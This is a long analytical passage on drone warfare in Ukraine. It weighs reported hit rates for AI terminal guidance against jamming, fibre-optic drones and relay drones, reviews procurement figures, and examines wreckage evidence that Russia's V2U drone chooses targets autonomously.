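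Hits also achieved less than the videos on social media suggest. Most of the team's sorties went against targets that a mortar or a reusable bomber drone had already struck. Only a single-digit percentage of missions were precision strikes that no other available weapon could have delivered. A mortar shell costs less than $100, according to Jajcay, so even a drone with an excellent hit rate may be a poor choice if a mortar can reach the target. Damaged targets often stay where they are, so the team's 43 percent hit rate may be higher than it would have been against moving vehicles.

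A low hit rate also gives a target more time to leave. Jajcay's sorties took about 15 minutes from request to strike in the best conditions. At that pace, a crew flying one drone at a time would need an hour and 40 minutes on average to get a hit at a 15 percent success rate, and 20 minutes at 75 percent. Guidance could therefore be valuable even to an army with plenty of drones.

### Which failures guidance could prevent

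Jajcay's account is unusual in giving percentages for several causes of failure. The last row below is what remains after subtracting his figures from 100:

| Result of the sortie | Share |
|---|---|
| Success | 43% |
| Lost to enemy jamming | 31% |
| Lost to friendly jamming without warning | about 3% |
| Lost to interference from other drones | at least 3% |
| Hit the target but did not explode | about 10% |
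| All other causes | about 10% |

The remaining tenth has to cover hills and buildings that block the signal, batteries that die in flight, collisions with trees and power lines, and misses. That seems low, since Jajcay writes that even experienced pilots routinely miss and that drones tend to lose their link near the ground. Terrain may have caused some of the losses in the jamming row. The 31 percent also includes flights that commanders ordered when enemy jammers were almost certainly running, so it partly reflects their decisions.

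This team lost drones to jamming or interference on 37 percent of sorties. About one in five of the drones that did reach their targets failed to explode. At that rate, if guidance had brought all the lost drones to their targets, it would have added about 30 successes per 100 sorties and raised the success rate to roughly 73 percent. That is within CSIS's range, so 70–80 percent is not an absurd claim for a crew of this standard.

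It is close to the best case, however, because guidance can't save a drone that loses its link before the pilot has seen the target. If guidance had saved half of the 37, the team would have succeeded 58 percent of the time. At the prices above, a hit would have cost about $1,030 instead of $1,160. Guidance might also have saved some of the drones in the last row. But with these warheads, the team would have succeeded only about 81 percent of the time even if every drone had reached its target.

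Terminal guidance also helps when a drone loses its signal for reasons other than jamming. In August 2026, 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*, relaying Business Insider, quoted Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who works as an analyst for Ukraine's 413th regiment, RAID. He said that the Hornet, a mid-range attack drone connected to its pilot through the Starlink satellite network, can lose its signal in a steep dive or a sharp turn. The target lock then completes the attack.

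Signal delay is another such problem. CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds between drone and pilot. In that time, a truck at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 m, so the pilot is steering at a place the truck has already left. Onboard software avoids this delay because it processes the camera's images on the drone. It also makes up for some of the skill that new pilots lack, which matters because they have the lowest hit rates. An army that trains many pilots quickly would gain a good deal from onboard guidance even against an enemy without jammers.

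Bad weather mostly keeps drones from flying, so it barely affects hit rates per sortie. Jajcay lists wind, rain, snow and fog as conditions that ground FPV drones, and adds that few have night vision although winter nights in Ukraine last 14 hours. The Institute for the Study of War, in its account of the fighting in autumn 2025, cited a senior Ukrainian officer who said that 30 to 40 Russian soldiers could slip into the city of Pokrovsk at a time in rain or fog, compared with no more than 10 otherwise. Software that steers by an ordinary camera does not solve the problem of drones being grounded by weather.

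Jamming is therefore the largest cause of failure in the only itemised record here, and it gives crews a strong reason to want guidance modules. But if a unit's hit rate doubles after it fits them, that alone doesn't show that jamming caused half of its earlier misses.

### Reports from crews that use guidance

Pilots who fly with guidance describe it as decisive in particular attacks. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Hunder, 2025), a Reuters report from November, quotes a 58th Brigade pilot with the call sign Mex, who had recently struck what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 km away. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he said. He is well placed to judge that flight, but one success that a pilot chose to recall is little evidence of how often such attacks fail. People in the industry told Reuters that the software often still needs improvement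 and that its performance depends on battlefield conditions.

The 58th Brigade had used TFL-1, The Fourth Law's guidance module, since March 2025, according to a UNITED24 Media article on the module's launch that includes praise from the brigade. Mex may have been flying the same product, in which case his testimony and the brigade's praise come from one customer and should not count as separate confirmations.

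Two other units gave widely differing hit rates for TFL-1. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* summarises reporting by Le Monde from November 2025. One frontline unit hit its targets on all of its first 10 launches, including targets in places radio signals could not reach, and then ordered 30 more modules. A pilot of the 412th Nemesis Brigade said about half of the first 20 strikes succeeded.

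Both samples are small. At the 95 percent confidence level, ten hits in ten launches are compatible with a true hit rate of about 70 percent or higher, and ten in twenty with a rate between about 27 and 73 percent. The two units may also have attacked different things. A Nemesis engineer said that reliable guidance was extremely difficult to achieve, especially recognizing soldiers on foot without advanced optics. At a 50 percent success rate, a $600 drone costs $1,200 per hit, slightly more than Jajcay's team paid per hit without any module. The module therefore saved Nemesis money only if its crews' hit rate without it, which is not available, was below about 42 percent.

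Most reports from 2026 count hits or describe use without giving a hit rate. The Nemesis brigade hit more than 4,200 targets between the start of December and mid-January, according to ArmyInform's *Over 4,200 targets in half a winter* (2026), which relays the brigade's press service. The total includes more than 1,300 soldiers, about 200 vehicles and over 140 artillery systems. The announcement does not give the number of launches, so no hit rate can be calculated, and it does not separate drones with guidance from the rest.

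In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) responds directly to Jajcay, arguing that his disappointment was justified at the time but that AI guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem, first on FPV drones in 2025 and then on mid-range drones in 2026. Axe cites wide adoption and a wave of strikes on Russian supply convoys as evidence. The strikes show that many drones get through, but the number of strikes would also rise if Ukraine launched more drones with the same hit rate.

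Janes (2026), a defence intelligence publisher, reports, citing a defence source, that most Hornet strikes over three months in mid-2026 used AI guidance. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the software contributed to any one strike. The Hornet's maker, Perennial Autonomy (formerly Swift Beat), declined to comment on the piloting system, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*.

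Operators disagree about whether the software spots targets better than they do. In Radio Svoboda's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (2026), one operator praises an AI that marks a target from a kilometre away, when the pilot may not see it at all. This contradicts the Unmanned Systems Forces officer who said that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could spot. The two may have used different cameras and models, and a soldier is more likely to remember times when the software surprised him.

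### Why the reported rates are hard to compare

Several of the most favourable figures come from The Fourth Law, which sells the module. Its chief executive, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told Litnarovych in September 2025 that the module had made drone strikes two to four times as effective. Defence Connect's *The Fourth Law announces successful results* gives the company's claim as two to five times. The newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports a combat hit rate of around 80 percent for the company's own drone, which costs $480 with the module installed.

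Claims that hit rates multiplied are hard to judge without the starting rate. Because no rate can exceed 100 percent, only crews that start at 20 percent or lower can improve fivefold. Jajcay's team started too high to improve even threefold. If the 80 percent is right and the gain is two- to fourfold, the customers previously hit their targets 20–40 percent of the time, which is plausible. The company has an obvious interest in quoting its best results, but it also has access to more flights than anyone else and could easily support its claims by publishing launches and hits together.

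Sources define "success" differently. Jajcay required an explosion on the right target. CSIS's interviewees accepted a strike within a "reasonable radius", meaning the drone probably hits the tank or trench but not necessarily its weakest point. A strike that damages a tank's tracks but leaves the crew alive counts as a success by one standard but perhaps falls short by another. A careless count will also include hits on decoys, because the drone hit the object it was aimed at.

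Where the count starts may matter even more. A manufacturer can reasonably count only the drones that lock on, since its module does nothing before then, but an army cares about every drone it launches. Suppose that 60 of 100 drones get close enough to lock on and 48 of those hit. The success rate is 80 percent per lock-on but 48 percent per launch. Both rates are correct, but comparing the 80 percent with a per-launch rate for ordinary drones would exaggerate the module's benefit.

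Crews also decide when to use guidance, and their choices can bias hit rates either way. If they save the modules for heavily jammed areas, guided drones will face the hardest missions and look less effective than they are. If they use them on large vehicles in clear weather, where the software locks on best, the drones will look more effective than they are. The best pilots may also receive the new equipment first, and they would have hit more often than other pilots even without it.

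Ordinary drones have since improved, so Jajcay's 43 percent is not a safe baseline for 2026. Molloy reports that FPV drones have moved toward digital video and frequency hopping and now use a much wider range of frequencies than in 2023. Jammers along the front do not cover the whole range. A unit that compares its guided drones of 2026 with its unguided drones of 2024 will credit the software with some of the gains from better radios. Jammers have also changed over that period, and nobody has published figures that separate these effects.

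### What a fair comparison would record

No army or manufacturer has published a randomised comparison of drones with and without guidance. The cleanest trial would fit every drone with the same guidance module and randomly decide, before each launch, whether the pilot may switch it on. Drones in both groups would then have the same weight, price and radio equipment, and nobody's opinion of the software could affect which missions used it.

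The log would begin with the request rather than the launch, so that refusals and faulty drones are counted. For each flight, it would record the pilot's experience, the distance, the weather, the target's type and movement, when the pilot locked on, and when the link failed. Signal readings, which some guidance systems already show on the pilot's screen, could help distinguish jamming from signal loss caused by terrain. People who did not know whether the guidance was on would judge the footage. They would record separately whether the drone arrived, what it struck, whether it exploded and what damage it did. Strikes on decoys, civilians and friendly troops would go in separate categories.

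A fair trial also needs fibre-optic drones as a third group. They make up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych (2026). For a crew that can choose cable, the relevant comparison is between onboard autonomy and fibre-optic drones, rather than ordinary radio drones. The most useful figures would be the cost and time per hit for each of the three groups against the same targets.

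A trial needs more flights to detect a smaller effect. If guidance raised the hit rate from 15 to 75 percent, a couple of dozen flights would almost certainly show it. For an 80 percent chance of clearly detecting a rise from 43 to 58 percent, the more cautious estimate for Jajcay's team, a trial would need about 170 flights in each group. That is not many for Ukraine's forces, which use thousands of drones a day, but ordering a crew under fire to leave its guidance off would be hard to justify. While guidance modules are scarce, the army could instead draw lots to decide which brigades receive them first and compare those brigades with the ones still waiting.

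## What production and purchasing show about autonomy and its rivals

An army that loses drones to jamming can buy several remedies. If jamming pushes cheap drones toward onboard autonomy, Russia and Ukraine should have bought guidance software in large quantities once jamming became severe. Both armies looked for it early, but the first jam-proof drones that either flew in large numbers were controlled through a cable.

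### Machine vision before 2025

FPV drones reached the battlefield in 2023 because Ukraine was short of artillery shells, according to Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council. By mid-2023, developers on both sides were working on machine vision. The Institute for the Study of War describes Ukraine's effort as a response to Russian electronic warfare, which was cutting off drones before they reached their targets. Russia introduced machine vision on its Lancet-3 in the second half of 2023. In February 2024 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital transformation minister, promised a Ukrainian equivalent, and Ukrainian forces demonstrated drones with machine vision a month later.

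Jamming was therefore the stated motive from the start, but few purchases followed. CSIS found that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when its industry built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds. Samuel Bendett, a specialist in Russian drones, put Ukraine's use that year at about 1.5 million in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), the transcript of a public discussion. *Ukraine's Defense Tech Industry* (Savchii and Schönborn, 2026) put production at 2.2 million. By these figures, the AI order was between 0.4 and 0.7 percent of the total. Breaking Defense (2025) describes the 10,000 as drones that definitely used AI guidance, so the true number may be higher, but even five times as many would have been less than 4 percent of the total.

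Such a small order could mean that the army didn't much want guidance, or that nobody could yet sell it a working version. Manufacturers' complaints support the second explanation. One chief executive told the Institute for the Study of War's sources in the summer of 2024 that weak guidance algorithms were holding developers back. The manufacturer who complained about moving targets in May 2025 added that terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones, which fly longer distances. Crews had more trouble getting quadcopters, the usual type of FPV drone, within range of a target.

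### Better radios and relay drones

Changing the radio keeps the pilot in control and needs no vision model, but it can take a long time if the manufacturer did not design the drone to resist jamming. Skydio built its X2 to American military requirements from the early 2010s, when the military expected to fight in places like Iraq and Afghanistan, where there was little electronic warfare. Skydio staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while developing a jam-resistant replacement, according to CSIS.

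Ukrainian companies can change radios more easily than cameras. Savchii and Schönborn estimate that Ukrainian suppliers provide 70 percent of the control receivers and transmitters in the country's unmanned systems, but only 14 percent of the thermal cameras. A manufacturer can therefore respond to a new jammer largely with domestic parts, but depends mostly on imports to make its vision software work at night. However, a new frequency helps only until the enemy's jammers cover it, and the radio may still lose contact behind a hill.

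A relay drone can help when hills block the pilot's signal, because it carries a repeater high enough for both the pilot and the attack drone to reach it. It also shortens the distance to the attack drone. At equal transmitter power, a relay 2 km away delivers 25 times the signal strength of a pilot 10 km away. This still isn't enough close to a jammer. When the attack drone is 200 m from a jammer of the same power, the jammer's signal is 100 times as strong as the relay's. Without a relay, it would be 2,500 times as strong as the pilot's.

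Some fixed-wing "mothership" drones carry up to six FPV drones over Russian positions, release them and relay their signals, according to Kateryna Bondar, who wrote CSIS's study of Ukrainian autonomy and spoke in a CSIS discussion. The army has to pay for this second aircraft, and if it goes down, every drone that depends on it loses contact. CSIS found that relays were not always available or reliable when conditions at the front changed quickly.

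### Cable instead of software

Bondar told a CSIS audience in May 2025 that AI is "really hard" and that a glass-fibre cable was a much simpler way for Ukrainian developers to overcome jamming. Russia was the first to use fibre-optic drones on a large scale. Bendett said they badly damaged Ukrainian supply lines in Russia's Kursk region, which Ukraine had invaded in 2024, and were largely responsible for driving Ukrainian forces out of most of the region.

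The Institute for the Study of War concluded in June 2025 that both armies had had trouble with machine vision and had turned to fibre-optic drones instead. It judged that Russian developers probably wanted an advantage without waiting for machine vision to mature. Wire-guided weapons are decades old, and these drones were simple enough to make in large numbers.

Jamming therefore led both armies to buy fibre-optic drones, which are no more autonomous than the drones they bought before. The pilot flies by hand until impact, has a better picture than radio provides, and can break off the attack at any moment.

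Ukraine began mass-producing fiber-optic drones in 2025, according to Odessa Journal, and deliveries then rose quickly. Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense allows adjustment of contract prices for fiber-optic drones* cites a defence ministry figure of 374,000 delivered through the ministry's procurement agency in 2025. Denys Shmyhal, the outgoing defence minister, said 352,000 had arrived since July 2025, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). If the two figures count the same deliveries, only about 22,000 drones arrived in the first half of 2025, or somewhat more if Shmyhal's count ran into January.

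By April 2026 the army had already received another 344,000 or so, over 92 percent of the 2025 total. That is 86,000 a month if the count ran to the end of April, or about 115,000 if it stopped at the end of March, compared with an average of 31,000 a month in 2025.

The fibre-optic share of all drones is harder to work out. Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* reports that Ukraine's army expected 3 million FPV drones in 2025, which would make the fibre-optic share about 12 percent. This fits military analyst Serhii Melnyk's estimate, given to Ukrainska Pravda in January 2026, that fibre-optic drones made up no more than 15 percent of drones along the front. The share in early 2026 was between a third and a half if the army kept receiving FPV drones at the 2025 rate, but only about a fifth if FPV deliveries doubled.

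StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* (2026) puts the share in April at 32 percent for Ukraine and 24 percent for Russia, without naming a source. The 70 percent share in Ukraine's National Guard is well above any estimate for the whole army. Units differ widely in what they can get. An officer of the Khartiia brigade said the state directly supplied up to about a third of the fibre-optic drones units needed, and that the rest came through online marketplaces, unit budgets and soldiers' own money.

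Information about Russian output comes mainly from one manufacturer. Alexey Chadayev, head of the Ushkuynik centre, said that Russia made more than 50,000 fibre-optic drones a month, twice as many as before, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia doubles fiber-optic drone production in 2025, ISW says* (2025). That would be 600,000 a year, and Bendett estimated that Russia used up to 4 million drones of all kinds in 2024, so the fibre-optic share may also have been around 15 percent. However, a Ukrainian pilot told Ukrainska Pravda that the Russians seemed to have switched almost completely to fibre, which may well be true of his part of the front.

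### What the cable costs

A fibre-optic drone's spool weighs more than a kilogram, which leaves less capacity for explosives or batteries. Most units fly these drones 15 to 25 km, although manufacturers claim up to 50. Soldiers told Ukrainska Pravda about defective batches and problems with the thread as it unwinds in flight. Winding is the hardest production step, because one kink ruins the spool and a momentary power cut can spoil a whole batch. Russia buys its spools ready-wound from China, while Ukrainian companies had to learn to wind their own, mostly on homemade machines.

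The price of the thread rose sharply in early 2026. Yevhen Sukhynin, founder of the manufacturer Ptashka Drones, had a contract at about $5 per kilometre when the supplier asked for roughly $20 more, according to OSINTukraine (2026). Other buyers saw prices rise three- to sixfold in two months. For the thread alone, this gives:

| Length of cable | At $5 per km | At $15 per km | At $25 per km |
|---|---|---|---|
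| 10 km | $50 | $150 | $250 |
| 20 km | $100 | $300 | $500 |
| 40 km | $200 | $600 | $1,000 |

At the old price, 20 km of fibre cost about as much as The Fourth Law's guidance module, so a buyer could choose mainly by performance. At $25 per kilometre, the same length costs as much as an ordinary FPV drone. Ukraine's procurement agency attributed the increase partly to demand for drones and partly to the worldwide construction of AI data centres, which use large amounts of the same fibre. The AI boom may thus have made onboard guidance more attractive by raising the price of its main rival.

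The ministry stayed with cable after the price rise. It changed its contracts so that prices could follow the cost of components, as dev.ua's *The Ministry of Defense updated the drone procurement mechanism* reports, and called fibre-optic drones critically important. This suggests that it did not yet regard guidance modules as an adequate substitute. The large deliveries of early 2026 are weaker evidence of this, since some may have come from contracts signed before the rise.

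### AI guidance from Spiderweb to the supply roads

The drones that attacked Russian bombers in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 used AI as a fallback to find and strike their targets when they lost signal, according to Ukraine's account in Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. The Institute for the Study of War concluded the same month that neither army was using AI drones at scale. The two accounts are compatible because a single raid needs relatively few drones, and its planners can prepare the software for a known type of target.

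Ukraine announced much larger numbers the following month. It signed a memorandum with Swift Beat, Eric Schmidt's company, for "hundreds of thousands" of drones in 2025 and more in 2026, according to the President of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Swift Beat Sign Memorandum to Expand Production of Unmanned Systems* (2025). These figures were plans, however, and covered several types of drone. In *Memorandum Between Ukraine and the U.S. Company Swift Beat, LLC* (2025), President Volodymyr Zelenskyy presented the agreement mainly as a way to build interceptors, which are drones that bring down other drones.

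The Pentagon also agreed to pay $50 million for 33,000 AI "strike kits" from Auterion, an American-German software company. That is about $1,500 per kit, many times the price of The Fourth Law's module. Auterion had previously shipped thousands, its chief executive said in Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion to deliver 33,000 AI drone strike kits to Ukraine*. How many of the 33,000 were for attack drones is unclear. RBC-Ukraine's *Unprecedented boost* (2025) describes them as primarily for interceptors and gives a delivery date of the end of 2025. The 33,000 kits would equip less than 1 percent of the 4 million drones that Savchii and Schönborn estimate Ukraine produced that year.

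Evidence of combat use is better for Swift Beat's products. Its Bumblebee, a small attack drone, had flown thousands of combat sorties by the end of 2025, according to developers and soldiers cited in Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report. In one strike described in the Times article, reposted as *Ukranian Drones*, a pilot with the call sign Lipa locked a Bumblebee onto a warehouse that Russian soldiers were using and gave up control. The drone lost its signal on the way down, kept adjusting its course and exploded against an outside wall, while another drone filmed it. Drones flown by hand had missed the same building. It was unclear whether the explosion hurt anyone inside.

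The Hornet, a larger fixed-wing drone from the same company, extended this kind of attack far behind the front. Trench Art's *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone* (2026) describes a Ukrainian corps flying so many Hornets in May that they sometimes crossed paths while looking for supply trucks up to 160 km away. An analysis by the France 24 Observers, carried by Modern Ghana, covers 13 strike videos from several units, nine of them filmed more than 80 km from the front. The videos establish that strikes happened well beyond the reach of any cable, but they don't show the typical distance because units choose which ones to publish.

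Ukraine makes tens of thousands of such "middle-strike" drones a year, compared with millions of FPV drones, according to Axe. Even if all the middle-strike drones had AI guidance, they would make up only about 1 percent of the country's drones. They could still have a large military effect, because destroying a supply truck 100 km behind the front affects everyone waiting for its cargo.

Official figures for 2026 are less informative about AI than about fibre-optic drones. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Smart weapons* lists more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision in combat use, over 200 companies that make AI-enabled drones, and 46 AI products on the state's online marketplace. These are counts of designs, manufacturers and products, so a system with ten aircraft counts the same as one with ten thousand. For fibre-optic drones, the ministry gives the number delivered.

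*Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* reports that the ministry signed contracts for drones of all types worth 333.6 billion hryvnias in the first half of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026) puts the total at about $8 billion. FPV drones made up the largest share, but the total does not separate those with AI guidance from those without. The ministry was buying both AI-guided and fibre-optic drones to counter jamming. Fedorov, by then defence minister, had said that purchases of interceptors, FPV drones, fibre-optic drones and longer-range strike drones would all rise significantly, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine doubles multicopter drone procurement in early 2026*.

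Russia's purchases are harder to follow. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone with a homing system, in May 2025, almost a year after first showing it. Russia also uses the Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone, and Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* dates the first confirmed combat use of one with a camera and an AI module to June 2025. Both reports are good evidence that the equipment exists, but neither gives a number of aircraft.

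### Reasons other than jamming

Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and CSIS found that Ukrainian officers and manufacturers broadly agree that machines should replace people in direct combat. This creates demand for unmanned weapons, but not necessarily for autonomous ones. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi without infantry, using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones, all remotely controlled by people. Autonomy relieves a shortage of pilots only when one person can run several drones, and Bendett told CSIS's audience that there was almost always at least one operator for each drone.

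The enemy may also detect and attack the pilots. A pilot who can switch off the transmitter after lock-on is harder to find by radio. The Fourth Law hopes drones will eventually take off, strike and return in complete radio silence. A cable also avoids radio transmissions, but its limited length keeps the pilot fairly close to the front.

Pilot skill is a stronger reason for guidance, because a cable does little to make up for a lack of it. Breaking Defense mentions pilots who are exhausted, frightened or poorly trained alongside those who lose their signal to jamming. Moving targets make the pilot's job harder. According to CSIS, a drone that chases a truck from behind closes in slowly, which gives the pilot time to correct. If the truck is approaching, the two close in fast and the pilot has to predict where they will meet. If it is crossing from the side, the pilot has to keep realigning.

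Terminal guidance has also become a priority for interceptors, and dozens of companies are working on it, according to Censor.NET's *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works*. The stated purpose is more effective air defence. An interceptor has to hit a small, fast-flying target, which would be difficult by hand even with a perfect radio link.

Investors and foreign companies have motives for favouring software that would exist without jamming. According to KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026), the largest investments in Ukrainian defence technology in 2025 went to AI and software companies because investors saw them as less risky than weapons production and less subject to export restrictions. Foreign companies also want to call their products "battle-tested in Ukraine", as CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, observed. A cable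 offers much less to an investor who wants to own valuable software.

Yet investment can't explain why the work began. Developers were already working on machine vision in 2023, when investment in the sector totaled $6.7 million, according to Savchii and Schönborn. They put the total at $59 million in 2024 and $129 million in 2025. The 2025 total is less than 2 percent of what Ukraine's ministry committed to drones in half of 2026. Investors probably influence which products companies develop, but the ministry has far more influence over how many of them the army gets. The totals leave out what foreign firms such as Swift Beat spend on their own development, which could be substantial.

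The competing remedies solve different sets of problems:

| Problem | Better radio | Relay drone | Cable | Terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming around the target | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes, after lock-on |
| Jamming on the approach | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Hills and buildings | Little | Mostly | Yes | Yes, after lock-on |
| Unskilled or tired pilot | No | No | Little | Yes |
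| Moving target | No | No | Little | Partly |
| Target 100 km away | Rarely | Sometimes | No | Yes, if the drone can get there |

### How far jamming explains the purchases

Cable and guidance both protect against jamming around the target, but only guidance gives an unskilled pilot much help. If jamming were the only reason to buy guidance, armies would use it mainly where cable was too short, too heavy or too expensive. They would have no reason to put it on a drone that jamming cannot affect.

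Ukraine's plans go well beyond that. The ministry's stated aim is for 100 percent of drones on the front line to have computer vision and AI. Taken literally, this includes fibre-optic drones, which would gain no protection from jamming but could become easier to fly. The interest in interceptors also suggests the army would want guidance even with reliable radio links. However, the 100 percent figure is an aim, and officials may have been thinking only of radio-controlled drones when they set it.

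The timing supports jamming as the original cause, but not as the only one. Russian jamming was defeating Skydio's drones in 2022, developers began looking for a solution in 2023, and AI guidance spread in 2025 and 2026. The delay is explained by immature software and by control through a cable, which worked sooner. Jamming also kept changing during those years, so its growth may have contributed to the later purchases.

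The case that jamming drives autonomy is strongest for middle-strike drones. Ukraine's ministry attributes the use of AI on them to interference with satellite navigation and to air defences that make predictable routes dangerous, according to Euromaidan Press. These drones fly too far to be controlled by cable. Without jamming, they could navigate by satellite and would have little need to match the ground below with stored pictures. Their target lock would still be useful, because a steep dive alone can break the Hornet's satellite link. Jamming therefore seems to be the decisive reason for their navigation software but only one of several reasons for their terminal guidance.

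For FPV drones, the most informative evidence would be what crews choose when both guidance modules and cable are available. If jamming were the main driver of demand for modules, units in heavily jammed sectors would order more of them than units elsewhere, and orders would fall wherever cable became plentiful. If pilot skill mattered more, new units would order the most modules, regardless of jamming. Ukraine probably has the records needed to check this. Combat units choose their own equipment on DOT-Chain Defence, a state marketplace, and the government planned to make about 70 percent of its drone purchases through it in 2026, according to Ukrainska Pravda. The published totals are not broken down by sector or type of guidance, so they cannot show whether jamming or pilot skill matters more.

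### Why armies stop short of full autonomy

Most drones in the war do not choose their own targets, although jamming that cuts the link before a pilot sees a target should push them to do so. The Norwegian report *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* ("Jamming forces AI drones forward in Ukraine"; Valle, 2026) describes drones that pilots fly by hand until software takes over for the last part of the flight. Valle writes that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily.

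There are practical reasons to agree. Bendett told a CSIS audience that units already shoot down friendly drones when they fail to inform one another, and a drone that selects targets by appearance could also attack friendly vehicles. The Institute for the Study of War expects Russia to need an elaborate system for storing and analysing battlefield data before it can train drones to tell targets apart and avoid friendly aircraft. A commander may also want to destroy a particular air defence launcher, not the first truck the software recognises. A cable or a target lock lets the pilot choose the target and still get past the jammer.

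Full autonomy has advantages unrelated to jamming. The Fourth Law plans drones that fly to a point on the map, drop a bomb and come back. These drones could be reused, and one pilot could launch several because they would need no piloting after launch. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, has predicted that by 2027 people will be fully or partly removed from decisions about which targets to attack, according to Euromaidan Press. Zelenskyy also thinks AI may be taking the lead in combat decisions by 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

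For now, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says a human operator makes the final decision on selecting and attacking a target. A drone that has lost its link can attack within that rule only if the operator made the decision before the link failed.

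## What wreckage shows about drones that fly without a radio link

Since 2025, Ukrainian investigators have recovered Russian attack drones that had no way of contacting a pilot. Either people set such a drone's target before launch, or its software selected the target in flight. Wreckage is good evidence of a drone's parts but much weaker evidence of what its software did in flight.

### What each clue leaves open

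A drone without an antenna cannot receive commands or send back video by radio. Investigators need most of the airframe to be sure there was no antenna, because an explosion can tear off a short wire, and some antennas are just a metal track on a circuit board. They also have to rule out a spool of optical fibre, which can carry the same signals. Drones that failed to explode are therefore better evidence than fragments. Even an intact drone with no antenna or fibre shows only that nobody was in contact with it, not that it could choose a target.

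A drone's onboard computer shows what the drone could have done. AIN and the Molfar Intelligence Institute write that a board like the Raspberry Pi is enough to navigate by camera or follow a target marked by an operator. Detecting and classifying targets takes something like the Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer for robots. A Jetson in a cheap drone suggests that its builders wanted target recognition, although the same computer can also match terrain or process video. The Vector, a reconnaissance drone with a human operator, also carries an Nvidia robotics computer.

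Pictures of the ground stored on the drone show where people meant it to go. If they include the target, the drone may have steered toward a spot that a person had marked. If they cover only the route, something else had to guide the last part of the attack.

Readable software is the most informative find. A recognition program normally includes a list of the classes it can assign, which shows what the drone could look for. A downloaded model keeps its original labels unless someone changes them, so the label "person" would not show that a drone was hunting people. An unusual label is stronger evidence of what the drone was meant to find. MS COCO, the public photo collection, has no class for propane tanks, so a model that recognises them needed special training or started from a different collection.

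The code alone cannot show whether recognition was switched on during a particular flight or which object it picked, but a flight log might. Investigators could also run the recovered program on video of the approach and see which objects it marks.

Radio silence can be observed only before the crash. Silence in the last few seconds fits ordinary terminal guidance, because a pilot who has locked on to a target can switch off the transmitter. Silence all the way from launch does not fit that explanation, but the drone may still have used a frequency that nobody was monitoring, or the mobile phone network, where its signal is hard to pick out among ordinary phones.

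Footage of an attack can be evidence that a person was flying the drone. ZALA Aero, which makes Russia's Lancet drone, said a Lancet had hit a fast Ukrainian sea drone. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, CSIS, April 2026) reports that Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought the manoeuvres looked like a human pilot's.

### The V2U

The same report describes the V2U, a Russian attack drone with a warhead of up to 3 kg and an estimated range of 40–60 km. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile phone network, so an operator could have had some contact with them. Those from October and November had no modem or other means of communication. They flew low without GPS, using onboard sensors, including a laser that measured height above the ground.

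Bondar reads the change as a move to fully autonomous operation. The change shows that the drone could operate without a radio link by autumn, but not what the earlier modems were for. Operators may have used them to steer, or engineers may have used them to monitor tests and collect data. If they were for testing, the software could already have been choosing targets in the summer.

The onboard computer was a Jetson Orin that reportedly ran a trained version of YOLOv5, a vision model anyone can download. If so, Russia built its most autonomous cheap drone on off-the-shelf AI. Bondar also writes that the drone recognises vehicles, infrastructure and people by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification", which is hard to reconcile with YOLOv5 because that model gives every object it detects a class label. The difference matters because software that picks targets by contrast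 and motion, without classifying them, cannot be limited to attacking tanks.

Evidence that V2Us choose their own targets comes largely from their behaviour. In May 2025, seven of them reportedly left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. The drones may have selected the target themselves, but an operator could also have seen the gathering and redirected them, because the V2Us recovered over the next two months still had modems.

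The evidence for swarming is weaker. Groups of six or seven V2Us fly at staggered heights with distinctive markings on their wings. Bondar suggests that they recognise one another by camera, but says this is an inference. Frontliner, whose timeline draws on the CSIS report, says the V2U coordinates with dozens of others and does not mention this uncertainty.

### A judgement from open sources, and its critics

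Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". The research used only open sources, combining Russian policy documents and official statements with posts from more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, some of them closed or semi-closed groups of engineers. Bondar checked these against interviews with Ukrainian military personnel, and foreign specialists on the Russian armed forces helped verify technical interpretations.

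The conclusion about the V2U therefore depends on Ukrainian analysis of intercepted drones and on accounts of how they behaved. The report's pictures of the drone are AI-generated, so readers can't use them to check the hardware. Still, Bondar does not accept every claim of autonomy, and found no evidence that Kronshtadt, a Russian manufacturer that has promoted drone swarms since 2021, had ever fielded a swarm.

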